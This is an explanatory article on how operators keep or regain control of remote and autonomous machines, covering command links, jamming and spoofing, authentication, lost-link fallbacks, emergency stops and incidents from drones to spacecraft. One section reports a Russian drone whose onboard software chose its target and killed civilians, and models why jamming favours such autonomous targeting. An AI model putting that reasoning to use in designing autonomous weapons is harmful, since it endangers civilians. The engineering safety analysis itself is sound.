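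The companies told Markey that their vehicles reject unsafe or outdated advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". The Austin school bus incident, in which an assistant gave a wrong answer, is some reason to doubt this. Markey's office asks whether she was looking at an old picture, but the NTSB's preliminary account did not explain the mistake.

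Time stamps offer some protection. ICAO requires them to manage the order of messages, and May Mobility told Markey that its system blocks expired commands. A designer could let a stop command remain valid for longer than a command to move, because an old stop command usually delays a car by a few seconds, while an old command to move could send it towards a pedestrian who stepped out after the assistant answered.

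Satellite links have a minimum delay that no network upgrade can remove. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and come down. A command and its confirmation together take at least twice that. This delay is one reason the Air Force has traditionally landed its large drones using a crew near the runway with a direct radio link.

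### A command nobody meant to send

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned US Navy vessel at Channel Islands Harbor in California. The vessel received a command that nobody had meant to send, accelerated and capsized the support boat. Emergency responders pulled the support boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026), which relies on a single news report from DefenseScoop, attributes the accident to software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the vessel's own systems and separate autonomy software.

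The problem here was that the link delivered a command the vessel could carry out. Engineers protect messages against random errors by attaching a check value calculated from the contents. With a 32-bit value, a randomly garbled message passes the check only about once in 4.3 billion times. But a console or program that sends the wrong command attaches a valid check value to it, so the check doesn't catch the mistake. At Nogales, the command to close the fuel valve was valid in the same sense.

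Because a boat under tow doesn't need its own engine, the vessel's software could have had a "towing" setting that blocked every command to accelerate until someone on the spot released it. Disconnecting the propulsion by hand would be safer still, since it doesn't rely on the software that had just failed. But either measure could keep the crew from using the engine quickly if the tow rope broke near rocks.

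The Japan Times reported another accident during a Navy test off California in 2025. One drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat struck its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Two competing companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. The report does not establish that a command link failed, but the accident shows that stopping one machine gives little protection when others nearby keep moving.

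### Jamming and false positions

Jamming is deliberate interference that adds enough noise to stop the receiver from picking out the message. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a transmitter ten times as far away delivers one hundredth of the power. A jammer close to the machine may therefore overpower a distant operator's signal, even if the jammer's transmitter is weaker. ICAO says link transmitters are to use no more power than they need, which reduces accidental interference with other users but also leaves less power in reserve against a jammer.

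False navigation signals, or spoofing, can make the machine miscalculate its position even when the command link works. If false signals place the mower 20 metres east of its true position, the keeper's map could show it on the lawn while it rolls into the pond. Her stop button still works, but she has no reason to press it unless she looks at the camera picture. Spoofing therefore defeats the override at the first step, when she has to notice the problem, while jamming defeats it at the fourth, when the command has to arrive. Spoofing would also disrupt any fallback behaviour that depends on satellite navigation.

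A machine can guard against false positions by comparing satellite navigation with sources that a radio signal can't alter, such as motion sensors and cameras. A large disagreement should trigger an alert. The designer then has to decide, as on Qantas flight 72, which source the computer should use and for how long.

Accidental interference can look much like an attack. At the Vivid Sydney festival in 2026, part of a thousand-drone display over Darling Harbour flew out of formation, and almost 90 drones fell into the water. Nobody was hurt. An article on ScienceAlert by two Australian robotics professors repeats the explanation that radio interference was the cause, but names no investigator or organiser as the source. It doesn't specify whether the interference affected commands or navigation, and it doesn't suggest that anyone caused it on purpose.

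The number of failures suggests a shared cause. If each drone had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, about ten would fall in a typical show, and 90 would be practically impossible. Radio interference could be that cause, but so could a software error common to all the drones or a gust of wind. Until an investigation rules those out, interference is only a plausible explanation.

### Keeping intruders out and operators in

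An intruder who seizes the channel controls the machine and may be able to lock the operator out. The usual defence is authentication, in which the console proves its identity before the machine accepts a command. Typically the console holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a code for each message. The machine checks the code and rejects the message if the code is wrong. If the calculation includes the time or a serial number, the machine can also reject a genuine command that an intruder has recorded and sent again later.

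ICAO requires that an aircraft be able to confirm at any moment that an authorised station is controlling it. May Mobility told Markey in a letter that digital certificates identify both ends of the connection to its vehicles (released with Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Its staff also need more than a password to log in.

Aurora protects its driverless trucks mainly by limiting what anyone can do remotely. Interiano writes that the trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither Aurora's staff nor an intruder can drive one remotely. An intruder therefore has much less to gain by breaking in, but remote staff also can't steer or brake if the truck's software makes a bad decision at speed.

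Authentication can wrongly accept an intruder or reject the rightful operator. An operator may be locked out because a certificate has expired, a clock has drifted until every genuine message looks out of date, or the phone she needs for login has a flat battery. If a system wrongly rejects one genuine command in a thousand, it blocks stop commands at that rate too, and stricter checks tend to raise the rate. To the operator, a rejected command looks like a dead link, although the radio is working. May Mobility's letter explains how the company blocks expired and unauthorised commands, but not what an assistant should do if her credentials fail.

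Companies can reduce the risk by keeping spare keys, warning staff well before certificates expire, and checking access at the start of each shift instead of during an emergency. They could also require weaker proof for a stop command than for a command to move. This seems sensible for the park mower, since a false stop only leaves some grass uncut. For a fleet of driverless cars, it would give an intruder an easy way to block a city's streets. A fixed-wing aircraft can't use the rule because it can't stop in mid-air.

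### Weapons without a link

Armies also respond to jamming by building weapons that can finish an attack without an operator. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws largely on *New York Times* reporting, gives the findings of Ukrainian commanders and investigators. Russian operators had sent the drone towards the station, but software on board chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

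Wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks on the city contained small Nvidia computers and no radio antennas. A missing antenna is weak evidence that a drone selects its own targets, since drones can fly to fixed coordinates with decades-old technology. The software is stronger evidence. The computer's contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read both the terrain images it used for navigation and the code listing the objects to attack. Ukraine is a party to the war, and no independent examination supports its officials' account. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian self-targeting drone killing someone.

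A simple comparison shows how jamming changes the incentive. Let p be the chance that a drone hits its target when an operator steers it over a working link, q the chance when software guides it, and j the chance that jamming cuts the link before impact. The software-guided drone hits more often if

q > (1 − j)p

Suppose a human operator succeeds in 80 per cent of attacks when the link works and in none when it is jammed, while targeting software succeeds in 30 per cent whether or not there is jamming. With these invented values, software succeeds more often than the operator once jamming cuts more than 62.5 per cent of links. Better jamming therefore makes even mediocre targeting software attractive.

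This explains why an army would add the software, but not why it would leave out the radio. A drone that follows its operator while the link works, and its software afterwards, hits with probability (1 − j)p + jq, which is higher than the software's rate alone as long as the operator is the better guide. Leaving out the radio must therefore have some other benefit, such as lower cost, less weight or making the drone harder to detect. All three are plausible, because the Molniya is a cheap, mass-produced model and none of the half-dozen or so drones in the July wave was transmitting. Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in control but limits the drone's range.

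A drone without a receiver cannot be jammed by the enemy or commanded by its own side. The operators in this attack could choose the petrol station as the target and decide whether to launch, but no one could call the drone off once it was in the air, even when it flew toward an apartment building.

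## What the machine does when no command arrives

A machine that stops receiving commands still does something, even if it only carries on with the last one. Its designers have to decide beforehand how it should respond when commands stop.

If the mower has received no command for an hour, the park keeper may be happy with the mowing, she may be asleep, or the radio may be dead. Engineers can detect a dead radio by having the console send a heartbeat, a short message transmitted at regular intervals even when the operator has no orders to give. When the heartbeats stop arriving, the mower treats the link as broken. But the console sends them whether or not the keeper is awake, so, like the weight on the pedal at Waterfall, they don't show that the operator is conscious.

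Designers mostly choose from six kinds of fallback behaviour:

| Fallback | Suits | Goes wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A mower on level ground | Something is close behind, or the machine is blocking a road |
| Hold position or circle | An aircraft with plenty of fuel and empty airspace | The link never returns |
| Continue as planned | A route that is safe and that other people expect | The operator was about to change the route |
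| Return to base | A machine that has flown out of radio range | The way home crosses traffic or high ground |
| Land | A small drone over an empty field | There are people or water underneath |
| Self-destruct | A rocket heading for a town | The fault was temporary, or the debris falls on the town |

### How long to wait

Each valid message usually resets a lost-link timer, and the fallback starts when the timer reaches a set limit. ICAO gives no figure for the limit, but *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a procedure sheet for a military drone called the Shadow, sets it at 15 seconds. The Shadow then flies straight to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" at 2,000 feet above the ground, or at its assigned altitude if that is lower, and circles there. If an hour passes without a link, the drone shuts down its engine and comes down by parachute.

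When the Shadow loses its command link, it holds first and ends its flight only if the link does not return. Its crew must enter this plan before launch, including where the aircraft will come down. The border patrol's lost-link routes did not include such a location at the time of the Nogales crash.

The table below compares limits for a drone flying at 36 metres a second (70 knots). It assumes six fades an hour, with exponentially distributed lengths averaging two seconds. A false alarm is a temporary fade that starts the fallback.

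| Limit | False alarms | Distance flown before the fallback starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | One every 2 hours | 180 m |
| 15 s | One every 300 hours | 540 m |
| 30 s | One every 545,000 hours | 1,080 m |

Lengthening the wait from 5 to 15 seconds removes nearly all the false alarms. A further increase to 30 seconds removes the rest, but doubles the distance the drone covers after a real failure. Long fades are probably more common in practice than in this distribution, since a hill can block a signal for minutes. False alarms would then fall more slowly as the wait grows.

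The best limit is the one at which waiting another second would cost as much as it saves. If fades average τ seconds and occur λ times an hour, real failures occur μ times an hour, a false alarm costs F, and each second of unsupervised flight costs U, that limit is roughly

T = τ ln(λF / μUτ)

With the fades above, one real failure every 1,000 hours, and a false alarm considered as bad as 60 seconds of unsupervised flight, T is about 24 seconds. Treating false alarms as ten times as bad adds less than 5 seconds, because F is inside the logarithm, but if fades last four seconds on average instead of two, T rises to about 46 seconds. Measuring the fades on a particular link therefore helps an engineer choose a limit more than working out exactly how bad a false alarm would be.

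A remotely driven car cannot use limits like these. If the link fades for two seconds at 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres with nobody steering, so fades must last only a small fraction of a second.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy helicopter drone, the MQ-8B Fire Scout, lost its control link during a test flight from the Navy's airfields around Patuxent River, Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The drone's fallback was to return to base, but it flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) quotes a Navy captain who put the distance at 23 miles (37 km). The operators then restored the link by switching to another ground control station and brought the helicopter back.

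Accounts differ on how long this took. A Navy spokesman told reporters it was about 20 minutes, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, but Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) reports more than half an hour. A helicopter could cover 23 miles in either time, averaging 69 mph over 20 minutes or 46 mph over 30. CBS News presents the spokesman's figure as the time until the helicopter was back at the field, but it probably covers only the time without contact. A 46-mile round trip in 20 minutes would require an average of 138 mph, which is implausibly fast for this aircraft.

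The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register, drawing on Aviation Week, adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, cancelling the routine. The software may have treated this single late message as proof that the link had recovered, and so dropped the route home while no operator could give it another. ICAO later required a pilot to take a deliberate action to resume control, which would help with this sort of fault as long as the aircraft stays on its fallback route until then.

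The spokesman said the aircraft had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident. Those hours are weak evidence that the fallback worked, because only a lost link tests it. If links failed once in 100 hours, for example, 1,000 hours would contain ten tests, and a fallback that failed one time in ten would have a 35 per cent chance of passing them all. Testers who only switched off the transmitter would not have found the fault that The Register describes, because no late command could arrive.

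The helicopter's transponder still signalled to air traffic controllers that it had lost communications, and the Navy kept the FAA informed. Malenic reports in *Northcom Chief Eyes Light-Attack Planes For Homeland Role* that Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who commanded the air defence of North America, said his staff had considered shooting the helicopter down but were "not close" to doing so. He wanted to avoid shooting it down over a populated area. The Navy grounded its six Fire Scouts, restricted how they could fly, and developed a software change.

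### Choosing the least expected harm

Even a fallback that runs perfectly can be the wrong one for the situation. An international standard for the safety of car electronics, ISO 26262, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Brettin, Braun and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, build their argument about lost links on this definition. Applied to a fallback a, it gives an expected harm of

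H(a) = P(s₁) × h(a, s₁) + P(s₂) × h(a, s₂) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the situations the machine might be in, P is the probability of each, and h is the harm that the fallback would do there. The designer should pick the fallback with the lowest total.

Take a remotely driven car on a straight road that has just lost its link. The harms below are invented, on an arbitrary scale.

| Fallback | Empty road | Vehicle close behind |
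|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 1 | 40 |
| Brake gently | 3 | 10 |
| Continue at the same speed | 20 | 20 |

Braking hard is the best choice on an empty road and the worst with a vehicle close behind. If p is the probability that a vehicle is close behind, the expected harm is 1 + 39p for braking hard and 3 + 7p for braking gently. The two are equal when p is 6.25 per cent, so the car should brake gently when p is higher than that.

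A rear-facing sensor would let the car do better than any fixed choice. If a vehicle is close behind 30 per cent of the time, always braking hard has an expected harm of 12.7 and always braking gently has one of 5.1. Braking hard when the road behind is clear and gently when it isn't would reduce the expected harm to 3.7. The car would not need to steer itself, but the sensor would have to work when the link has failed.

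The probabilities in the formula should describe conditions when links fail, which may differ from those of an average drive. Mobile networks can slow down where many people gather, and traffic is often dense in the same places. If links fail more often in dense traffic, a car that loses its link is more likely than usual to have somebody close behind it, and a designer who uses the average for the whole day will make the car brake too hard.

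### Braking with someone behind

According to Brettin and colleagues, many companies and regulators assume that a remotely driven car can simply brake to a standstill when it loses its link. They tested this assumption in a simulation, taking the starting positions from drone footage of real traffic on a straight city road with a 50 km/h limit. They selected about 186,000 scenes in which one vehicle was clearly following another. In each scene, they treated the vehicle in front as remotely driven, cut its link, and made it brake.

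The vehicle in front slowed either at 3.41 metres per second squared, which the paper took as a realistic emergency stop by an ordinary driver, or at half that rate. The driver behind reacted after a fixed delay and could brake at up to 3.41 metres per second squared. The paper ran every case with two models of that driver. One always braked as hard as it could after the delay, while the other, a standard model from traffic research, adjusted its braking to the gap and the speeds. Where the two models gave different results, the table shows both.

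| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions, harder stop | Collisions, gentler stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 s | 8.1% and 8.7% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% and 47% | 6% and 7% |
| 2 s | 49% and 73% | 19% and 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% and 86% | 37% and 83% |

Simple mechanics explains much of the pattern. If both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap of at least

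v × t

where v is the speed and t the reaction time. At 50 km/h and two seconds, that is 28 metres. Many people drive closer than this, relying on seeing why the car in front might brake, such as a red light or a child near the kerb. They can't see a radio link fail.

The study cites reaction times of 2 and 2.5 seconds from other road research, which are meant to cover nearly all drivers. An average driver would probably react faster, so the lower rows overstate the danger for most people. The percentages also don't predict how often crashes would happen. Brettin and colleagues didn't model how often links fail or how often another vehicle is close behind, and many of their scenes are consecutive frames of the same two vehicles. They also left out automatic emergency braking in the car behind, which could prevent many of the collisions. They conclude only that the danger is too plausible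 for a designer to ignore. The table supports that, particularly as a car that nobody is driving might well brake harder than 3.41.

Braking more gently reduces the risk of being hit from behind but increases the risk of hitting something ahead. From 50 km/h, the car needs about 28 metres to stop at the higher braking rate and 57 metres at the lower one, and it may drift out of its lane on the way. The simulation didn't count collisions with anything ahead, so it cannot show which rate is better overall.

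Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor" to deal with the danger in front. The operator sees the path the car would follow if the link failed, and has to keep it clear. If the corridor is long, she has to drive slowly. Shortening it requires the car to brake harder, which brings back the danger of being hit from behind. A pedestrian can also step into the corridor after the link has failed.

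Existing driver assistance can't replace a remote driver who has lost the connection. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash is imminent, and ordinary lane-keeping systems need somebody to supervise them. Brettin and colleagues conclude that a car would have to drive itself without supervision, at least for a while, to continue safely after losing its link. Companies may have chosen remote driving because they didn't have such a car.

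Regulators have mostly let companies choose the fallback. Germany's rules on remote driving require a system, distinct from automatic emergency braking, that brings the car to a low-risk state, but they do not specify what that system must be able to do. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, noted that another vehicle might hit a car that stops in its lane after losing its link. The Commission left each developer to show that its own system was safe enough.

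### Stops that block the road

A driverless car can still cause harm after it has stopped safely. When such a car cannot continue driving, it seeks a stable state, usually a stop, that engineers call the minimal risk condition. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that this concept accounts for collision risk but not for people who need to get past. In 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a shooting in Austin that killed three people. Emergency workers had to steer the car out of the way by hand.

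Tandon and colleagues collected incidents from news reports, San Francisco's transport agency, the city's legal filings, and a hearing in the California State Assembly in 2024. Five of the 11 entries in their table come from the hearing. In one entry, a driverless car blocked emergency vehicles and prevented police from responding to a mass shooting. In another, cars that pulled over in severe weather in Austin partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. San Francisco's agency complained of repeated unplanned stops that held up buses and trams.

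The collection shows that such stops happen, but it can't be used to work out how often, because Tandon and colleagues give no totals for trips or for stops that caused no trouble. They call the sample small and note that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. They say they tried to make it representative, but this is hard to check without a central record to compare it with.

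Several of the paper's cases have little to do with stopping, such as a delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine and a car that drove away from police officers. The paper also mentions a pedestrian who ended up underneath a driverless car after a human driver hit her. The text attributes the worsening of her injuries to the car's sudden stop, but the table describes the car dragging her. If it dragged her, the harm came from moving, and stopping in place would have been better.

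Most of these cars probably still had a working link. The cases are still relevant because a car that loses its link usually has the same fallback, and nobody can then tell it to move. Tandon and colleagues propose software that lets driverless cars recognise a police officer's gestures and follow spoken instructions, along with better maps of roadworks and kerbs and more help from remote staff. They cite one gesture-recognition system that was right almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, though only under controlled conditions. Smoke, bad weather or an unfamiliar gesture could make it much less reliable.

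When the link is down, remote staff can't help, but onboard software that understands a firefighter's gestures still could. It would partly replace California's emergency voice line, which can't help a disconnected car. It would also let anyone with a convincing uniform move the car. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the software estimate both what a gesture means and whether the person has the authority to give orders. A designer could limit the damage from a mistake by letting a stranger's signal move the car only a few metres at walking pace, which would usually be enough to clear a lane.

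### What air traffic controllers noticed

Aircraft without a link affect other people too, mainly the controllers who have to keep traffic away from them. Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, a study involving NASA's Ames Research Center, measured how much difference the choice of fallback made. Twelve retired controllers, with an average of 25 years' experience, handled a simulated version of the busy airspace east of Los Angeles. The traffic included one drone modelled on a Predator. Each controller did ten runs of 17 minutes, two with each of these events:

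- nothing went wrong;
- the drone lost its link and turned back to base after one minute;
- the drone lost its link and turned back after eight minutes;
- the drone lost its link, continued along its planned route, and returned to its mission altitude after one minute;
- the drone lost oil pressure and immediately began an emergency landing, descending by about 10,000 feet.

Fern and colleagues expected sudden or large manoeuvres to cause the most trouble, but found no statistically significant differences. Two aircraft came within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other an average of 0.6 times a run. This happened most often when the drone turned back after one minute (0.83) and least often during the emergency landing (0.46). As a sign of workload, the researchers measured how long controllers took to accept an aircraft from a neighbouring sector, which was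 between 57.5 and 62.7 seconds. Aircraft spent about eight minutes in the sector whatever the drone did. The controllers rated their workload slightly higher in the runs where nothing went wrong.

The controllers clearly preferred small changes with plenty of warning. They ranked continuing on the planned route first for safety, efficiency and workload, then turning back after eight minutes, turning back after one minute, and finally the emergency landing.

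These results are weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter. With only 12 controllers, a real difference between 0.46 and 0.83 could easily fail to reach statistical significance. A drone that turned back after eight minutes had at most nine minutes of the run left to disrupt other traffic. The controllers knew this airspace well and were used to slow aircraft on police work, and the drone's pilot used a script to contact them about the failure. Fern and colleagues point out that they never ran the traffic without a drone, and that the procedures they tested came from real flights, whose planners had designed them to cause little disruption. They did not test a drone that starts circling at once, which might have shown whether their measures could detect a problem.

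The delay that controllers prefer takes the drone farther from its base and, often, from a better signal. A Predator flying at 110 knots covers about 27 kilometres in eight minutes, compared with 3.4 in one. The delay makes sense if the route ahead is safe and the controller needs time to move other aircraft, but less so if the drone is flying towards a city.

Predictability also conflicts with the expected-harm rule. A drone that recalculated its best option each time might choose well on average, but a controller who could not predict its choice would have to keep traffic away from every route it could take. When Fern and colleagues wrote, the FAA was still agreeing on lost-link procedures separately for each aircraft and mission. A short list of standard procedures would be easier for controllers to learn, and planners could choose from it before each flight. The chosen route would sometimes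 be worse than a newly calculated one, but everyone would know it in advance.

### Waiting in space

Spacecraft can usually wait much longer for a command than cars or aircraft, because there is little to hit and nobody to obstruct. But no engineer can go out and repair them, so the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's robotic missions, builds them to help restore contact. According to JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), the main aim of the automatic responses is to reach a "safe, commandable state". *Fault protection techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the usual form of this state, a safe mode in which the spacecraft uses less power and behaves predictably while engineers find out what went wrong.

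JPL makes an exception for critical events. A probe firing its engine to enter orbit around a planet cannot switch to safe mode and wait for instructions, because without the burn it would fly past. It has to keep firing, even with a fault that would normally make it stop.

Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer that resets whenever a command arrives from Earth. According to the encyclopedia entry *Command-loss timer*, when the timer runs out, the spacecraft acts as though its receiver had failed. It may switch to a spare receiver, put itself into a safe state, or both. This also happens when the receiver works but controllers have sent nothing, so they have to send a command before the timer runs out even if they want no change. If the limit is too short, a holiday or a busy antenna on Earth could interrupt the mission, but if it is too long, a spacecraft with a broken receiver may run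 out of power before it tries the spare.

Voyager 2 recovered from a mistaken command in 2023. On 21 July, a series of planned commands accidentally turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth, according to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023). The probe was about 19.9 billion kilometres away, so the centre of its radio beam missed Earth by nearly 700 million kilometres, more than four times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Voyager 2 could no longer receive ordinary commands or send back data.

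As a fallback, the spacecraft resets its orientation several times a year to point its antenna at Earth, whether or not it has detected a fault. This corrects the antenna's direction regardless of what moved it, though the wait for a reset can last months. The next one was due on 15 October. Switching to a spare receiver would not have helped, because the receiver was working.

Controllers tried to restore contact before the automatic reset in October. By 1 August they had detected a faint signal that carried no readable data but showed that the probe was still operating. They then used an antenna in Canberra to send what JPL called a "shout", telling Voyager 2 to turn back towards Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the confirmation took as long to return. Data began arriving on 4 August, two weeks after the mistake and ten weeks before the reset was due. The attempt was easier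 to risk because, if it failed, the reset would still have been available.

If Voyager 2 permanently lost its ability to receive commands, its best fallback would be to keep operating. *Voyager 30 Year Plan* provides for a "Backup Mission Load", a set of instructions stored on board that lets the spacecraft continue without further commands. Continuing is a poor choice for a car that nobody is steering, but a probe leaving the solar system endangers no one, and stopping would lose the data it could still collect.

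Viking Lander 1 had been on Mars since 1976, and NASA expected to hear from it until 1994. In November 1982, controllers sent it new battery-charging software, which overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna, and they lost contact. For months, engineers sent commands based on their best guesses about the fault and the antenna's direction. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) explains that they had one more hope, an internal program that would start transmitting to Earth without any command. They planned to listen on 5 May 1983, the first date this could happen, and a week later to order the lander to switch to other transmitter parts. Neither step restored contact. The antenna still had to point at Earth for the program's transmission to arrive, so the faulty command may have disabled the fallback along with the link.

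A similar mistake contributed to the loss of another NASA spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, in November 2006. Scientific American reports that an update in June had written data to the wrong place in the spacecraft's memory. The data specified where to point the main antenna in an emergency, and the error also altered the instructions for the solar panels. In November, a command directed one panel past its limit. The spacecraft went into emergency mode and turned so that a battery faced the Sun. Its software treated the battery's heat as a sign of a full charge and stopped charging, so the power would have run out within 10 to 12 hours. Engineers could protect a spare copy of the emergency settings from ordinary commands and have the spacecraft compare it with the working copy before using either. They would still need a way to update the protected copy, because the right settings change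 as batteries age and the planets move.

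## Emergency stops and flight termination

Fallback behaviour usually runs on the same computer that steers the machine, so one fault can disable both. An emergency stop halts the machine and overrides its other functions. Rockets and some drones instead carry a flight termination system, which is separate from the normal controls and ends a flight by cutting the thrust or destroying the vehicle. Both are last resorts, so a fault that disables the other controls should not disable them too.

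### What makes a stop independent

A stop needs a sensor to detect the trouble (often a person), a power supply, a channel to carry the command, and an actuator that halts the machine. It is fully independent only if it shares none of these with the normal controls. The park keeper's mower could fall short on any of them:

| Part | Shared with the normal controls | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The keeper relies on the mower's camera, which has frozen | She can see the mower from the hut |
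| Power | A blown fuse disables the computer and the stop circuit while the motors keep running | The stop circuit has its own battery |
| Channel | The stop command uses the radio that has just failed | A second radio uses another frequency |
| Actuator | The stop command goes to the motor controller, which is the faulty part | A relay cuts the current to the motors |

Separate parts can still suffer common-cause failure. A technician who solders one radio badly, for example, may solder the other badly too.

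### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories.

| Category | What happens | The mower on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | It coasts, and rolls into the pond if its brakes need power |
| 1 | The machine slows under control, then loses power | The motors slow it, a spring clamps the wheels, and the power goes off |
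| 2 | The machine slows under control and keeps its power | The motors hold it on the slope, but a fault could start them again |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because category 2 leaves the motors able to move.

A category 0 stop depends on the least equipment, but it isn't always the quickest. If a heavy cutting drum takes 30 seconds to coast to rest and 2 seconds when its motor brakes it, cutting the power at once leaves it spinning for 28 seconds longer. A category 1 stop brakes the drum before cutting the power, but it may depend on a controller that is faulty. A separate timer can guard against this by cutting the power after, say, three seconds, whether or not the drum has stopped.

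### Stops that act on silence

A radio stop can be designed to halt the machine when it receives a command, or to halt it when a continuous signal is lost. If the transmitter's battery goes flat, the first kind can't stop the machine, while the second stops it automatically. However, the second kind also halts the machine when ordinary interference interrupts the signal.

In *AutoRally* (2018), Goldfain, Drews and colleagues describe a self-driving truck with a stop that needs a continuous signal. The truck is a fifth of full size, weighs almost 22 kg and can reach 90 km/h, and researchers use it to test driving at the limits of grip. Its safety system has three layers:

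- A relay disconnects the throttle signal if the operator releases a button on a handheld transmitter or the radio signal fails.
- A second control on the transmitter switches the truck between computer and manual driving.
- A software message disables self-driving. One button can send this message to every AutoRally truck within radio range.

The relay is "normally open", meaning its contacts are apart unless electricity holds them together. If the truck's electronics lose power, the contacts separate and the throttle signal stops. The transmitter also has its own radio link to the truck, which bypasses the onboard computer and its Wi-Fi.

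Goldfain and colleagues nevertheless state that the truck has no "true emergency stop", because the equipment to cut power to its motor, steering and brakes would be too large and expensive and would use too much power. The relay removes only the throttle signal, so the motor controller still has power, and a short circuit inside it could keep the motor turning. The throttle signal also controls the rear brake, so removing it might leave the truck coasting, depending on how the controller responds to a missing signal. Goldfain and colleagues report that in practice an operator can stop the truck and take over without delay. That is probably good enough for a small truck on a closed track, but not for a full-sized car with people nearby.

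### How often a rarely used stop fails

A stop may go unused for years, and nobody notices that it has broken until they test it or need it. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a technician tests it every T hours and repairs any fault. At t hours after a test, the chance that it has failed is about λt. Averaged over the whole interval, the chance that it fails when someone needs it is

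λT / 2

If an emergency stop has a failure rate of 0.000002 an hour (one failure every 57 years) and is tested yearly, T is 8,760 hours and the probability that the stop fails in an emergency is about 0.0088, or one in 114.

Adding a second channel, either of which can stop the machine, helps enormously if the two fail independently. The chance that both have failed is then (λt)², which averages

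(λT)² / 3

or about 0.0001, an 86-fold improvement. Simply multiplying the two averages would give (λT)²/4, which is too low because both channels are at their least reliable at the same time, just before the yearly test.

Now suppose that a fraction β of failures disables both channels at once. The chance of failure becomes

βλT/2 + ((1 − β)λT)² / 3

With β at 10 per cent, shared faults contribute 0.00088 to the probability that the stop fails, and independent faults only 0.00008. The total is about 0.001, so adding the second channel makes failure about nine times less likely, compared with 86 times if the channels shared no faults. More channels would barely help, because the shared faults disable all of them.

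| Arrangement | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| One channel, tested yearly | 0.0088 |
| One channel, tested monthly | 0.0007 |
| Two channels, tested together yearly, 10% of failures shared | 0.0010 |
| Three channels, tested together yearly, 10% shared | 0.0009 |
| Two channels, each tested yearly but six months apart, 10% shared | 0.0005 |
| Two fully independent channels, tested together yearly | 0.0001 |

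On these figures, testing one channel every month is slightly better than adding a second channel and testing both once a year. Testing the two channels six months apart roughly halves the risk without extra tests, as long as a technician who finds one channel broken checks the other immediately.

A test reveals only the faults it covers. Pressing the stop button while standing next to the mower, for example, tests the relay but not whether the signal reaches the far end of the park. If the yearly test misses a fifth of faults, and these are fixed only at an overhaul every ten years, the chance that a single channel fails when needed rises from 0.0088 to about 0.025.

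### The drone that flew away at Goodwood

The Airspeeder Mk II had a kill switch with its own battery and radio frequency. The switch passed a test just before take-off but failed about a minute into the flight, according to *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the accident report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch.

The Airspeeder was a 95 kg four-propeller drone, built as a three-quarter-scale version of a planned crewed racing aircraft. On 4 July 2019, its Australian maker, Alauda, demonstrated it to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. About 65 seconds after take-off, the drone levelled off without a command. The pilot told the colleague beside him, who tried the kill switch, but it had no effect.

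When the drone lost its command link, its fallback was to level itself and hold its last throttle setting. It had been climbing as it turned, so it kept climbing to about 8,000 feet, inside controlled airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. After more than four minutes its battery ran down, and it fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt.

The kill switch was less independent than its separate battery and radio suggested:

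| | Flight controller | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|
| Radio frequency | 915 MHz | 433 MHz |
| Battery | Its own | Its own |
| Equipment on the ground | Handheld transmitter | Laptop with a bare circuit board hanging from a cable |
| Box on the drone | Shared | Shared |
| Relay | Supplied the controller's power | Had to open to cut that power |

Alauda had wired the relay "normally closed", so its contacts stayed together unless the kill switch separated them. If the switch lost power, the flight controller kept running, the opposite of the arrangement on the AutoRally truck. The switch's radio was also one-way, so it could not send fault reports to the ground. After the test, the crew had no way of knowing that the switch had stopped working until they needed it.

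The AAIB could not establish why the switch failed, but it found several possible reasons:

- The relay and a battery lead had come off the switch's circuit board. Losing either would have disabled it, though the crash itself could have broken them off. When investigators reattached both, the switch worked every time.
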